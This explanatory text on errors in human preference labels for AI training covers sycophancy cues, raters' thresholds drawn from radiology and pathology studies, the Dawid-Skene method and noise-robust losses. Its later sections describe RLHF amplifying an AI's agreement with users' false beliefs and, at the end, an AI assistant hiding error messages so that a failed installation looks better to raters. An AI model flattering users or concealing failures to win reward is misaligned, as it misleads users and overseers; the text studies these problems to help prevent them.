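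Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and paired a helpful correction with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. Crowd workers without internet access generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. These pairs were much more difficult than ordinary ones because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts.

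More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and often justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to place answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer and the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one. In the remaining pairs, the answers were equally agreeable. The last two columns give the difference for particular kinds of claim.

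| Dataset | Chose more agreeable | Chose less agreeable | Difference | True factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When the answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the Anthropic data, the preference was much stronger for true factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, than for invalid moral ones. In Chatbot Arena, however, it was especially strong when the user's moral claim was invalid. These figures don't control for other differences between the answers, so raters may have chosen some of the agreeable answers because they were better in other ways.

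### What the standard methods learn from a cue

Suppose, as an invented example, that agreement with the user is a cue strong enough to mislead most raters. Each user states a belief, and each pair has one answer that agrees with it and one that disagrees. In 70% of pairs the user is right, so the agreeing answer is correct, and raters choose it 90% of the time. In the other 30% the user is wrong, so the agreeing answer is incorrect, and raters choose the correct answer only 35% of the time.

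The overall error rate is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.65, or 26.5%. Raters are therefore right 73.5% of the time, little better than the 70% they would get by ignoring the content and always picking the agreeing answer. Taken alone, the error rate looks like moderate noise.

A Bradley-Terry reward model that gives points for correctness and for agreement has to satisfy two equations:

correctness + agreement = log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

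correctness − agreement = log(0.35/0.65) = −0.62

The solution gives a weight of 0.79 points to correctness and 1.41 to agreement. When the user is wrong, the agreeing answer therefore scores 0.62 higher than the correct one. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimates of these weights more precise, and the model would still misrank 30% of pairs.

As in the earlier example with answer length, correcting for symmetric noise makes the mistake worse. With e set to the true average of 0.265, rDPO turns the 35% into (0.35 − 0.265)/0.47, or 18%. The corrected data imply that 82% of careful raters would choose the wrong answer. The 90% becomes (0.90 − 0.265)/0.47, an impossible 135%. Label smoothing raises the 35% to 43%, which reduces the wrong answer's lead but doesn't reverse it.

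Both corrections fail because they use the raters' majority to decide which answer is right. Real cues are usually much weaker than this one. The agreement weight of 1.41 is about four times the score difference implied by the 59% in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. But a cue that is weak on average can still decide the raters' choice on a minority of pairs, and training goes wrong on those pairs.

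### How training amplifies agreement

Even a modest preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens for prompts in which the user holds a false belief and every possible answer either agrees with that belief or corrects it.

They started with mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. These are the comparisons that determine whether the reward model favors agreement, because a comparison between two agreeing answers cannot raise one group above the other. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues took the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. They then averaged over the pairs that the language model would produce before training:

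bias statistic = average of log(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred))

In the invented example, raters choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time when the user is wrong, so the statistic is 0.62. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a positive statistic means agreeing answers get a higher average score, and a negative one means corrections do. If choices follow it only roughly, the statistic has to exceed a margin for this to hold, and the margin depends on how badly the reward model fits.

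The statistic depends on the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time on a tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer is −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score even though raters usually prefer agreement on nine of the ten pairs.

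Random flips can undo this protection. With a 10% flip rate, the recorded rates become 58% and 10.8%. The average rises to +0.08 because flips shrink strong preferences the most. Symmetric noise can therefore make a dataset favour agreement when raters' real choices lean slightly against it.

After optimization, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, as in the derivation of DPO. Scores therefore matter more when β is small. Suppose the original model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.62 higher than every correction. With β at 0.5, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 3.4, and the trained model agrees 46% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 99% of the time, even though only 65% of raters preferred the agreeing answer.

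Strong optimization also gives more weight to rare answers that score highly. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, score 3. Corrections have the higher average. With β at 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 15%. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.5, the persuasive answers raise agreement to 42%. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to fall.

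Shapira and colleagues then tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

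To test whether this tilt predicts behavior, the researchers had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the model agreed more often on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less often on the others. This may explain why some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimized against the reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic system.

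The 30% to 40% figure describes reward models and does not measure raters' errors. A reward model may favor a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, regardless of what its raters chose. The agreeing answers also came from explicit instructions to endorse the mistake, so they may differ from those a model would write without such instructions.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because they like answers that support the user or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. The evidence from Bhattacharjee and colleagues is mixed. Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers in their own conversations, showed the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims, but their overall preference was slightly weaker than that of Anthropic's crowd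 workers.

### Penalties for a known cue

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. To find its size, they average e^(r/β) separately over the agreeing answers and the corrections:

penalty = β × log(average for agreeing answers / average for corrections)

If the result is negative, training would already reduce agreement, so the penalty is zero. In the invented example the penalty is 0.62, which exactly cancels the agreeing answer's lead. The trained model then agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that prevents agreement from increasing, but it does not reduce the model's original sycophancy.

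The formula gives a different penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not test either version by training a model, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who had subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when selecting the highest-scoring answers.

The penalty requires a developer to know which user beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer leaves out a relevant objection. If the detector misses subtle agreement, training will reward answers that contain it.

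### Giving the cue its own term

A more general method is to model the cue's effect on raters and remove it from the reward. In the invented example, the developer would fit both weights, 0.79 for correctness and 1.41 for agreement, and then train the language model on the correctness score alone. The right answer would then score 0.79 higher than the wrong one in every pair.

The correction does not have to be exact, because subtracting any amount between 0.62 and 2.20 points for agreement ranks the right answer first in both groups. A smaller penalty leaves the wrong answer ahead when the user is wrong, and a larger one puts it ahead when the user is right.

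The developer can estimate the two weights separately only if the wrong answer has the cue in some pairs. If users were always right, the developer could estimate only the sum of the weights on correctness and agreement, 2.20. The developer also needs a measure of correctness that the cue does not affect. A neural reward model that reads the whole answer can learn to reward agreement in its main score, even if it has a separate term for agreement. Removing that term would then remove only part of the bias.

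Sharma and colleagues' regression had a separate term for agreement, but its truthfulness labels came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 also labeled confident, agreeable falsehoods as true, part of the cue's effect would appear in the regression as an effect of truthfulness. AI systems can follow the same cues as people. In the cases Schmidt and colleagues compared, an early distractor reduced the accuracy of ChatGPT 4.0, since overtaken by newer models, from 0.58 to 0.25.

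In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied a similar regression to a reward model's scores. They labeled texts for two features that developers wanted to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 "spoiler" features such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Each coefficient estimates how many points its feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

Training on Anthropic's preference data raised the reward model's coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered its coefficient for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so human comparisons can also make a reward model depend less on style. However, rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model less likely to match the human choices. Because Revel and colleagues treated those choices as correct, their method can find cues that mislead the reward model but not cues that misled the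 raters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing the data instead, by checking how strongly raters favor agreement in each group of comparisons and giving some groups more or less weight. Reweighting can help when a dataset contains too few users who are wrong. It cannot fix the invented example, where raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 90% of the time when the user is right and 65% of the time when the user is wrong. Any mixture of these two groups still rewards agreement, so the developer would need better judgements of the pairs where the user is wrong.

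### When a cue marks real quality

The main objection to all these corrections is that a supposedly misleading cue may be useful evidence. A longer answer may include a necessary warning, and a confident one may come from a system that is accurate on the subject. Removing the influence of length or confidence would then make the reward model worse.

It is hard to guess which features of an answer are informative. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language (18.6%) than in simple language (25.0%), but the crowd workers' estimates hardly varied with complexity. If the difference in errors is real, the raters overlooked a useful cue while following a misleading one. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. A user who needed those claims might reasonably prefer a longer answer that contained a mistake.

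A penalty on all agreement would also punish correct answers whenever the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of raters' preference for agreement came from such cases. They also warn that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Shapira and colleagues avoid penalizing correct answers by penalizing agreement only with false beliefs, but someone must first find out which beliefs are false.

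Raters' choices alone cannot show how much weight a cue deserves. In the invented example, raters pick the agreeing answer in 82.5% of pairs. That could mean that agreeing answers are usually better, that raters are strongly biased, or both. Expert reference labels would show that the agreeing answer is right in only 70% of pairs, so raters follow the cue more often than its accuracy justifies.

How much weight the cue should get depends on whether the reward model can check the user's belief. If it cannot, agreement is still useful evidence, but raters give it too much weight. A 70% chance of being right corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, while raters' choices imply 1.55. Without the cue, such a model would be right only half the time. If the model can check the belief, agreement adds no information about which answer is correct, and its weight should be zero.

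## Errors of threshold: calling too much or too little

Raters can make one-sided errors even when nothing in an answer misleads them. Two doctors may notice the same faint shadow on an X-ray and disagree about whether it is worth reporting. A rater's threshold is the amount of evidence they require before calling something abnormal, wrong or harmful. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one produces misses. Asking the same rater again does little to correct these errors, because their threshold will probably be about the same next time.

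### Separating skill from threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements based on uncertain evidence. It assumes that every case gives the reader some amount of evidence of abnormality. Abnormal cases give more on average, but some normal cases give more than some abnormal ones. In the simplest version, the evidence from normal cases follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from abnormal cases follows a curve of the same width with a mean of d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The reader calls a case abnormal when the evidence exceeds a threshold, t.

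Skill is d′, because the further apart the curves are, the easier it is to tell the cases apart. Researchers can calculate it from two observed rates:

d′ = z(share of abnormal cases called abnormal) − z(share of normal cases called abnormal)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table shows four imaginary readers.

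| Reader | Skill (d′) | Threshold (t) | Abnormal films called abnormal | Normal films called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, balanced | 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| Skilled, low threshold | 1.5 | 0.25 | 89% | 40% |
| Skilled, high threshold | 1.5 | 1.25 | 60% | 11% |
| Less skilled, balanced | 0.75 | 0.375 | 65% | 35% |

On 100 normal and 100 abnormal films, the second reader makes 40 false alarms and 11 misses, and the third makes 11 false alarms and 40 misses. Their overall error rates are identical, at about 51 errors each, so a single flip rate cannot distinguish them. The less skilled reader makes more errors than either, split equally between false alarms and misses.

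Real readers can differ in the same way. In *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature*, three radiologists judged 604 lymph nodes on scans of rectal cancer, and pathology had found 306 of the nodes malignant. The junior radiologist caught 37% of the malignant nodes and raised false alarms on 16% of the benign ones. The mid-career radiologist caught 55% and raised false alarms on 29%. These rates give a d′ of 0.66 for the junior and 0.70 for the mid-career radiologist, so the two were about equally skilled but used very different thresholds. The senior radiologist had a d′ of 1.37 but still missed 61% of the malignant nodes, because their threshold was the highest of the three. With one reader at each level, we can't tell whether experience caused any of these differences.

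### Do beginners call too much?

Radiologists reading screening mammograms usually make fewer false-positive calls as they gain experience. *When Radiologists Perform Best* (Miglioretti et al., 2009) examined about 1.6 million screening mammograms read by 231 US radiologists between 1996 and 2005, grouped by the radiologist's years in practice. Among radiologists without specialist training in breast imaging, the odds of a false positive fell by 11% to 15% a year over the first three years. In their first year, these radiologists recalled 33 women for each cancer they found, compared with 24 in their third year and 19 after 20 years. Radiologists with the specialist training had no such learning curve.

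The share of cancers that radiologists caught did not fall over those first three years. If they had only raised their thresholds, they would have missed more cancers as their false alarms decreased, so they must also have become better at telling which cases were cancer.

A smaller study found the same pattern. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who did not read mammograms routinely caught 84% of cancers, and the other 21 caught 85%. But the first group raised false alarms on 44% of the cancer-free mammograms (d′ = 1.17), and the second on 34% (d′ = 1.44). In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, after six months of training, 15 radiographers (the technologists who take the images) caught about as many cancers as US radiologists,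 but their median false-positive rate was 49.5%.

*Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004) found no evidence that experience improves radiologists' performance, and suggested that experience may instead change their threshold for calling a mammogram positive.

Outside mammography, the results vary. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, residents called 69% of chest X-rays positive for COVID-19 and an expert called 67% positive, which suggests similar thresholds. The residents' main problem was skill, since they caught fewer true cases (75% compared with 79%) and raised false alarms on more of the negative ones (42% compared with 20%). In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing*, three readers checked chest scans for tuberculosis, and the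 most experienced, with 22 years, made the most positive calls. That reader caught 84% of tuberculosis cases and raised false alarms on 37% of the others, while the reader with eight years' experience caught 73% and raised false alarms on 18%.

The tuberculosis study also shows that a rule for combining readers' judgments sets its own threshold. Counting a scan as positive when any of the three readers called it positive caught 91% of tuberculosis cases but raised false alarms on 47% of scans without the disease. A developer who removes every AI answer that any rater flags as harmful is using a low threshold, whatever thresholds the individual raters have.

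Training can also lower a threshold. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a practice set with immediate feedback and then a second set. Their sensitivity rose by 11.4% and their specificity, the share of normal cases they called normal, fell by 18.5%. They became better at locating lesions, but a measure of how well they separated cancer cases from normal ones fell by 5.4%. The two sets contained different cases, which may explain part of the change. Still, feedback that concentrates on missed problems could plausibly make raters of AI answers too quick to report them.

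### When a low threshold is sensible

A doctor with little skill may have a good reason to call too many cases abnormal. If missing a disease does more harm than a false alarm, someone who cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones should err on the side of false alarms.

Signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimizes harm:

t = d′/2 + log(k)/d′

where k is the number of healthy patients times the harm of a false alarm, divided by the number of ill patients times the harm of a miss. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients are ill and a miss does eight times as much harm as a false alarm. Then k is 80/160, or 0.5.

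| Reader | Threshold | Ill patients caught | False alarms among healthy patients | Harm per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (d′ = 1.5), best threshold | 0.29 | 89% | 39% | 49 |
| Less skilled (d′ = 0.75), best threshold | −0.55 | 90% | 71% | 72 |
| Less skilled, using the skilled reader's threshold | 0.29 | 68% | 39% | 82 |

The less skilled reader does best by catching about as many ill patients as the skilled one and accepting many more false alarms. This resembles the difference between occasional and routine mammogram readers. Telling the less skilled reader to copy the skilled reader's threshold would increase the harm from 72 to 82.

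Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found evidence that radiologists differ in skill as well as in threshold. They studied pneumonia diagnoses in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random, so radiologists see similar patients on average. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If radiologists differed only in threshold, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer.

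Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each radiologist has a skill and a threshold. From it they inferred that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones therefore use lower thresholds. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia. SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, reports that the study covered more than 4 million potential cases and that skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed ones. The estimated thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, but it is hard to explain by thresholds alone why radiologists who diagnosed more cases also tended to miss more.

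A threshold that is sensible for treating patients can still put errors into training data. If a developer wants to know whether an AI answer is actually dangerous, a cautious rater's false alarms are wrong labels. If the developer later adds a penalty for dangerous answers, the harm of missing one counts twice, once in the rater's threshold and once in the penalty.

### Confusion matrices and breast biopsies

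With more than two categories, a rater can be too severe about some and too lenient about others. A confusion matrix records this by showing how often the rater assigns each category to items of each true category.

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 115 practicing US pathologists with a panel of three specialists. Each pathologist diagnosed 60 of 240 biopsies, using one slide per biopsy. The categories, from mildest to most serious, were benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. The table is calculated from the paper's counts of all 6,900 diagnoses.

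| Panel's diagnosis | Called benign | Called atypia | Called DCIS | Called invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87.1% | 9.7% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Atypia | 34.7% | 47.8% | 17.1% | 0.4% |
| DCIS | 6.3% | 7.0% | 84.1% | 2.6% |
| Invasive | 0.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 96.1% |

Pathologists agreed with the panel on 75.3% of diagnoses. They disagreed with it on more than half of the atypia diagnoses but only about 4% of the invasive ones, whereas symmetric noise would spread the disagreements evenly over the categories. When they disagreed about atypia, they gave a milder diagnosis twice as often as a more serious one.

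Whether diagnoses are more often too mild or too serious depends on the mix of cases. In the study, 14.8% of diagnoses were milder than the panel's and 9.9% were more serious, but Elmore and colleagues had deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS. Ordinary practice is probably closer to 65% benign biopsies, 7% atypia, 5% DCIS and 23% invasive cancer. With that mix and the same confusion matrix, 4.0% of diagnoses would be too mild and 9.7% too serious.

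Pathologists with less practice were more likely to call too little, the opposite of the pattern in mammography. Those who saw fewer than five breast cases a week gave too mild a diagnosis 17% of the time, compared with 12% for those who saw 20 or more. They also gave too serious a diagnosis more often (11% compared with 9%), but that difference could be due to chance. The study excluded residents, so all of these pathologists were qualified.

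The panel is an imperfect reference standard. Its three members were unanimous on only 75% of the biopsies before discussion, and their individual diagnoses matched the panel's final diagnosis on 80% of the atypia cases. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. Some of the participants' apparent leniency about atypia may reflect the panel's severity. But the results changed little when the researchers treated the participants' most common diagnosis as correct in the 17 cases where it differed from the panel's.

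### The Dawid-Skene method

Developers rarely have a panel's verdict on every AI answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's confusion matrix without knowing any of the right answers. The original data came from five anaesthetists who read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each form once.

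The method starts with a rough guess at the true categories and improves it by alternating between two calculations:

1. For each item, take the share of raters who chose each category as a first estimate of the probability that the category is correct.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each category is and to fill in each rater's confusion matrix. An item with a 70% chance of being harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful item and 0.3 of a harmless one.
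3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item. For each possible category, multiply how common it is by the chance that each rater would give the label they gave if that category were correct. Then rescale the results so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three raters label AI answers as harmful or harmless, and the current estimate is that 20% are harmful. Raters A and B have low thresholds, so each calls 95% of harmful answers harmful, but also 40% of harmless ones. Rater C has a high threshold and calls 50% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones harmful. A and B flag an answer and C does not. Step 3 gives:

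harmful: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.090

harmless: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.125

The probability that the answer is harmful is 0.090/(0.090 + 0.125), or about 42%. A majority vote would label it harmful, but this method gives "harmless" a slightly higher probability because A and B raise so many false alarms.

The estimates come from patterns of agreement among raters. A rater with a low threshold flags many answers that nobody else flags, and the calculation attributes most of those flags to the rater's threshold. This works only if raters' mistakes are independent of each other among answers in the same true category. The calculation would also fit the data equally well with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped throughout, so it needs a starting point or an assumption that raters are usually right. The default in Pullin and colleagues' software is that raters have about a 60% chance of being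 right, but the data can override this.

The method needs a lot of data. With four categories, each anaesthetist's confusion matrix has 12 free numbers, so five matrices and the category frequencies make 63 numbers to estimate from 315 ratings. Pullin and colleagues note that the original method often produces implausible probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Their version avoids this by combining the data with prior assumptions. They also describe a variant that shares information between raters.

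Researchers can check the method on data where they know the right answers. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted it to an AI system that labels the same tissue slide several times from different views. Without using the true labels, the method identified the same main mistakes that the researchers found with them, such as reading heart tissue as muscle.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises using Dawid-Skene when several raters label the same items and seem to have different biases. It also describes GLAD, a method that gives each rater an ability and each item a difficulty. GLAD can represent an item that everyone finds hard, but its formula gives a rater the same chance of being right whichever category is correct, so it cannot represent a rater with a low threshold.

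Dawid-Skene has the opposite weakness. It assumes that all harmful answers are equally easy to recognize, whereas signal detection theory assumes that some are much closer to the borderline than others. *AGORA* (2026), which presents a method for combining ratings by AI judges, also treats quality as continuous and concludes that Dawid-Skene's categories are the wrong model in that case.

### What a comparison removes

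A rater who is equally severe about both answers in a comparison does not bias the result, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. Single ratings lack this advantage. Suppose answer A deserves 7 out of 10 and answer B deserves 6. If a rater who deducts two points scores A and an accurate rater scores B, A gets 5 and B gets 6. Randomly assigning answers to raters turns these differences in severity into noise. But if the severe raters mostly score medical answers, a model trained on the scores will learn that medical answers are worse.

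Accept-or-reject labels depend even more directly on the threshold. The skilled reader with the low threshold in the first table would reject 89% of harmful answers and 40% of harmless ones, while the one with the high threshold would reject 60% and 11%. It is unclear how much thresholds differ among raters of AI answers. The HealthBench physicians seem to have had similar thresholds, but different thresholds for harm may partly explain the gap between the more and less consistent PluriHarms raters.

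Differences in severity partly return when raters also say how much better an answer is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" as intervals of the difference between two scores, with the boundaries learned from the data. Suppose the difference is 1.5. A rater whose boundary for "significantly better" is 1 will choose that label or a stronger one 62% of the time, and a rater whose boundary is 2 will do so 38% of the time. The method learns one set of boundaries for everyone, so it averages over these two raters. An earlier method described in the paper multiplies the loss by 3 for the strongest preferences and by 1 for the weakest, which would give the first rater's choices more influence merely because that rater uses strong words more freely.

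A rater's threshold can also determine which of two answers they prefer. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and one answer says to go to the hospital immediately while the other says it is probably a strained muscle. Choosing between them means deciding whether the symptoms are dangerous. A rater with a low threshold for calling symptoms dangerous will tend to choose the first answer. The threshold's effect does not cancel out in the comparison, because it favors one answer over the other.

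Over many such pairs, the skilled rater with the low threshold picks the alarming answer 89% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A reward model fitted to these choices, with points for correctness and for alarm as in the earlier examples, gives 1.27 points for correctness and 0.87 for alarm. If it were fitted to a balanced rater's choices, it would give alarm no points. The less skilled rater from the pneumonia-style example, who minimizes harm by calling 71% of healthy patients ill, would pick the wrong answer more often than not whenever the reassuring answer was right.

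Raters with opposite thresholds can offset each other. If half the choices come from the skilled raters with low thresholds and half from those with high thresholds, 75% of choices are correct in both kinds of pair, and alarm gets no points. The result for these comparisons depends on whether the pool of raters leans one way overall.

### Is one-sided noise equivalent to symmetric noise?

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that it is. They let the flip rate be e₁ when raters would prefer the first answer in a pair and e₂ when they would prefer the second, with both rates below one half. If π is the share of pairs in which the first answer is preferred, they conclude that the noise is equivalent to symmetric noise with a flip rate of:

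π × e₁ + (1 − π) × e₂

They argue that swapping the two answers and reversing the label does not change the loss, so we can imagine shuffling the order of every pair. Each answer is then equally likely to come first, and both directions have the same average flip rate. In their example, the first answer is preferred 80% of the time, e₁ is 0 and e₂ is 0.5, which gives a symmetric flip rate of 10%.

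They then use a symmetric loss, in which the loss on a choice and the loss on its reverse always add to the same number. An example is the sigmoid loss, which is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. If a model gives a recorded choice a 2% chance, training with the sigmoid loss pushes the model towards that choice with a strength of about 0.02, compared with 0.98 for ordinary DPO. Labels that the model gives a very low probability therefore have almost no effect on training.

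The sigmoid loss worked well against random flips. When 40% of labels were flipped in a task comparing handwritten digits, a model trained with the ordinary loss ranked 58.3% of test pairs correctly, and one trained with the sigmoid loss ranked 68.8% correctly. When the same share of labels was flipped in Anthropic's preference data, a 3-billion-parameter language model had a win rate of 79.6% with DPO and 82.1% with the sigmoid loss. None of these experiments included one-sided errors.

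The equivalence holds when the error depends only on position. But Nishimori and colleagues motivate it with a rater who favors GPT-4's answers over those of GPT-3.5, an older model, regardless of quality. Suppose careful raters would choose the better answer 80% of the time, and each model writes the better answer in half of the pairs. One rater sees the answers in random order, never reverses a choice of the first answer, and reverses 40% of choices of the second. Another never reverses a choice of GPT-4's answer but reverses 40% of choices of GPT-3.5's. The formula gives both raters a symmetric flip rate of 20%, even though the second rater's errors depend on which model wrote the answer rather than on its position.

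| | Better answer chosen, without flips | With a rater who favors the first position | With a rater who favors GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer is better | 80% | 68% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5's answer is better | 80% | 68% | 48% |

With the first rater, the better answer wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. The average is 68% for every pair, exactly what symmetric noise at 20% would produce. With the second rater, GPT-4's answer wins most of the recorded comparisons even when it is worse. A symmetric loss follows the majority on each kind of pair, so it would rank GPT-4's answer first whether that answer is better or worse.

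The shuffling argument gets the average flip rate right, but the flip rate after shuffling still depends on which model wrote the better answer. The same point follows from the probability that the dataset records the first answer as the choice, where p is the probability without flips:

P(first answer recorded) − ½ = (1 − e₁ − e₂)(p − ½) + (e₂ − e₁)/2

The last term is a constant bias towards whichever answer comes first. It cancels out if the order is random, because it favors each answer equally often, but it always favors GPT-4 if GPT-4's answer always comes first.

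The rater in Nishimori and colleagues' own example is more extreme and always chooses GPT-4. This makes e₂ equal to 1, above the limit of one half that their proof assumes. No loss function could recover the better answer from such data, because every label is the same whatever the quality of the answers. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes noise that does not depend on the particular answers, and that real preference data often violate this assumption.

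The same formula describes a choice between an alarming and a reassuring answer, with the alarming answer in the place of GPT-4's and the rater's low threshold as the push towards it. Randomizing the order of the answers balances out a preference for the first position, but a rater with a low threshold will tend to pick the alarming answer wherever it appears. For the same reason, Dawid-Skene can detect only a preference for a position if the categories are "first is better" and "second is better". To detect a threshold, the developer has to label which answer is alarming and use the categories "alarming is better" and "reassuring is better".

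## Errors from missing knowledge or missing evidence

A rater who uses a sensible threshold, ignores every misleading cue and reasons carefully can still choose the worse answer if they lack knowledge or evidence. Suppose an AI system writes a program with a security hole. One rater reads the code but lacks the knowledge to recognize that kind of hole. Another has that knowledge but sees only the program's output, which doesn't provide the evidence they need. Both will probably approve the program, and would do so again if they rated it a second time.

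A developer can often tell whether a rater lacked knowledge or evidence by showing an expert exactly what the rater saw. If the expert spots the problem, the rater lacked knowledge. If the expert misses it too, the evidence was probably inadequate. The Munich students lacked knowledge in some cases and adequate evidence in others.

Teaching raters can fill gaps in their knowledge, but it cannot help them see an error message that the AI system has hidden.

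### Scoring what the AI appears to have done

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case of missing evidence. Developers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged it from a video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback.

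Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a formal model of such raters. An AI system carries out some sequence of events, s, that the rater cannot fully see. The rater sees only an observation, o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The apparent score of the observation is the average of the true scores, weighted by that belief:

apparent score of o = sum over every possible s of P(s given o, according to the rater) × true score of s

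The rater then chooses between two observations using the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent scores in place of true ones. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so the reward model learns the apparent scores, and training favors whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program that depends on it. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that the log looks the same whether the second installation failed or was never tried.

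Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time and hiding a failure subtracts one extra point. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried to install the program.

| What happened | What the log shows | True score | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs installed | Two success messages | 11 | 11 |
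| Driver installed, second program not tried | One success message | 1 | −0.2 |
| Second program failed, error visible | One success message, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Second program failed, error hidden | One success message | −5 | −0.2 |

The apparent score of the log with one success message is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5), or −0.2. When the rater compares a visible failure with a hidden one, the apparent scores differ by 3.8, so the rater prefers the hidden failure about 98% of the time. With full information, the rater would prefer the visible failure 73% of the time. This is a majority-wrong pair, even though the rater has the right values and drew a reasonable conclusion from the log.

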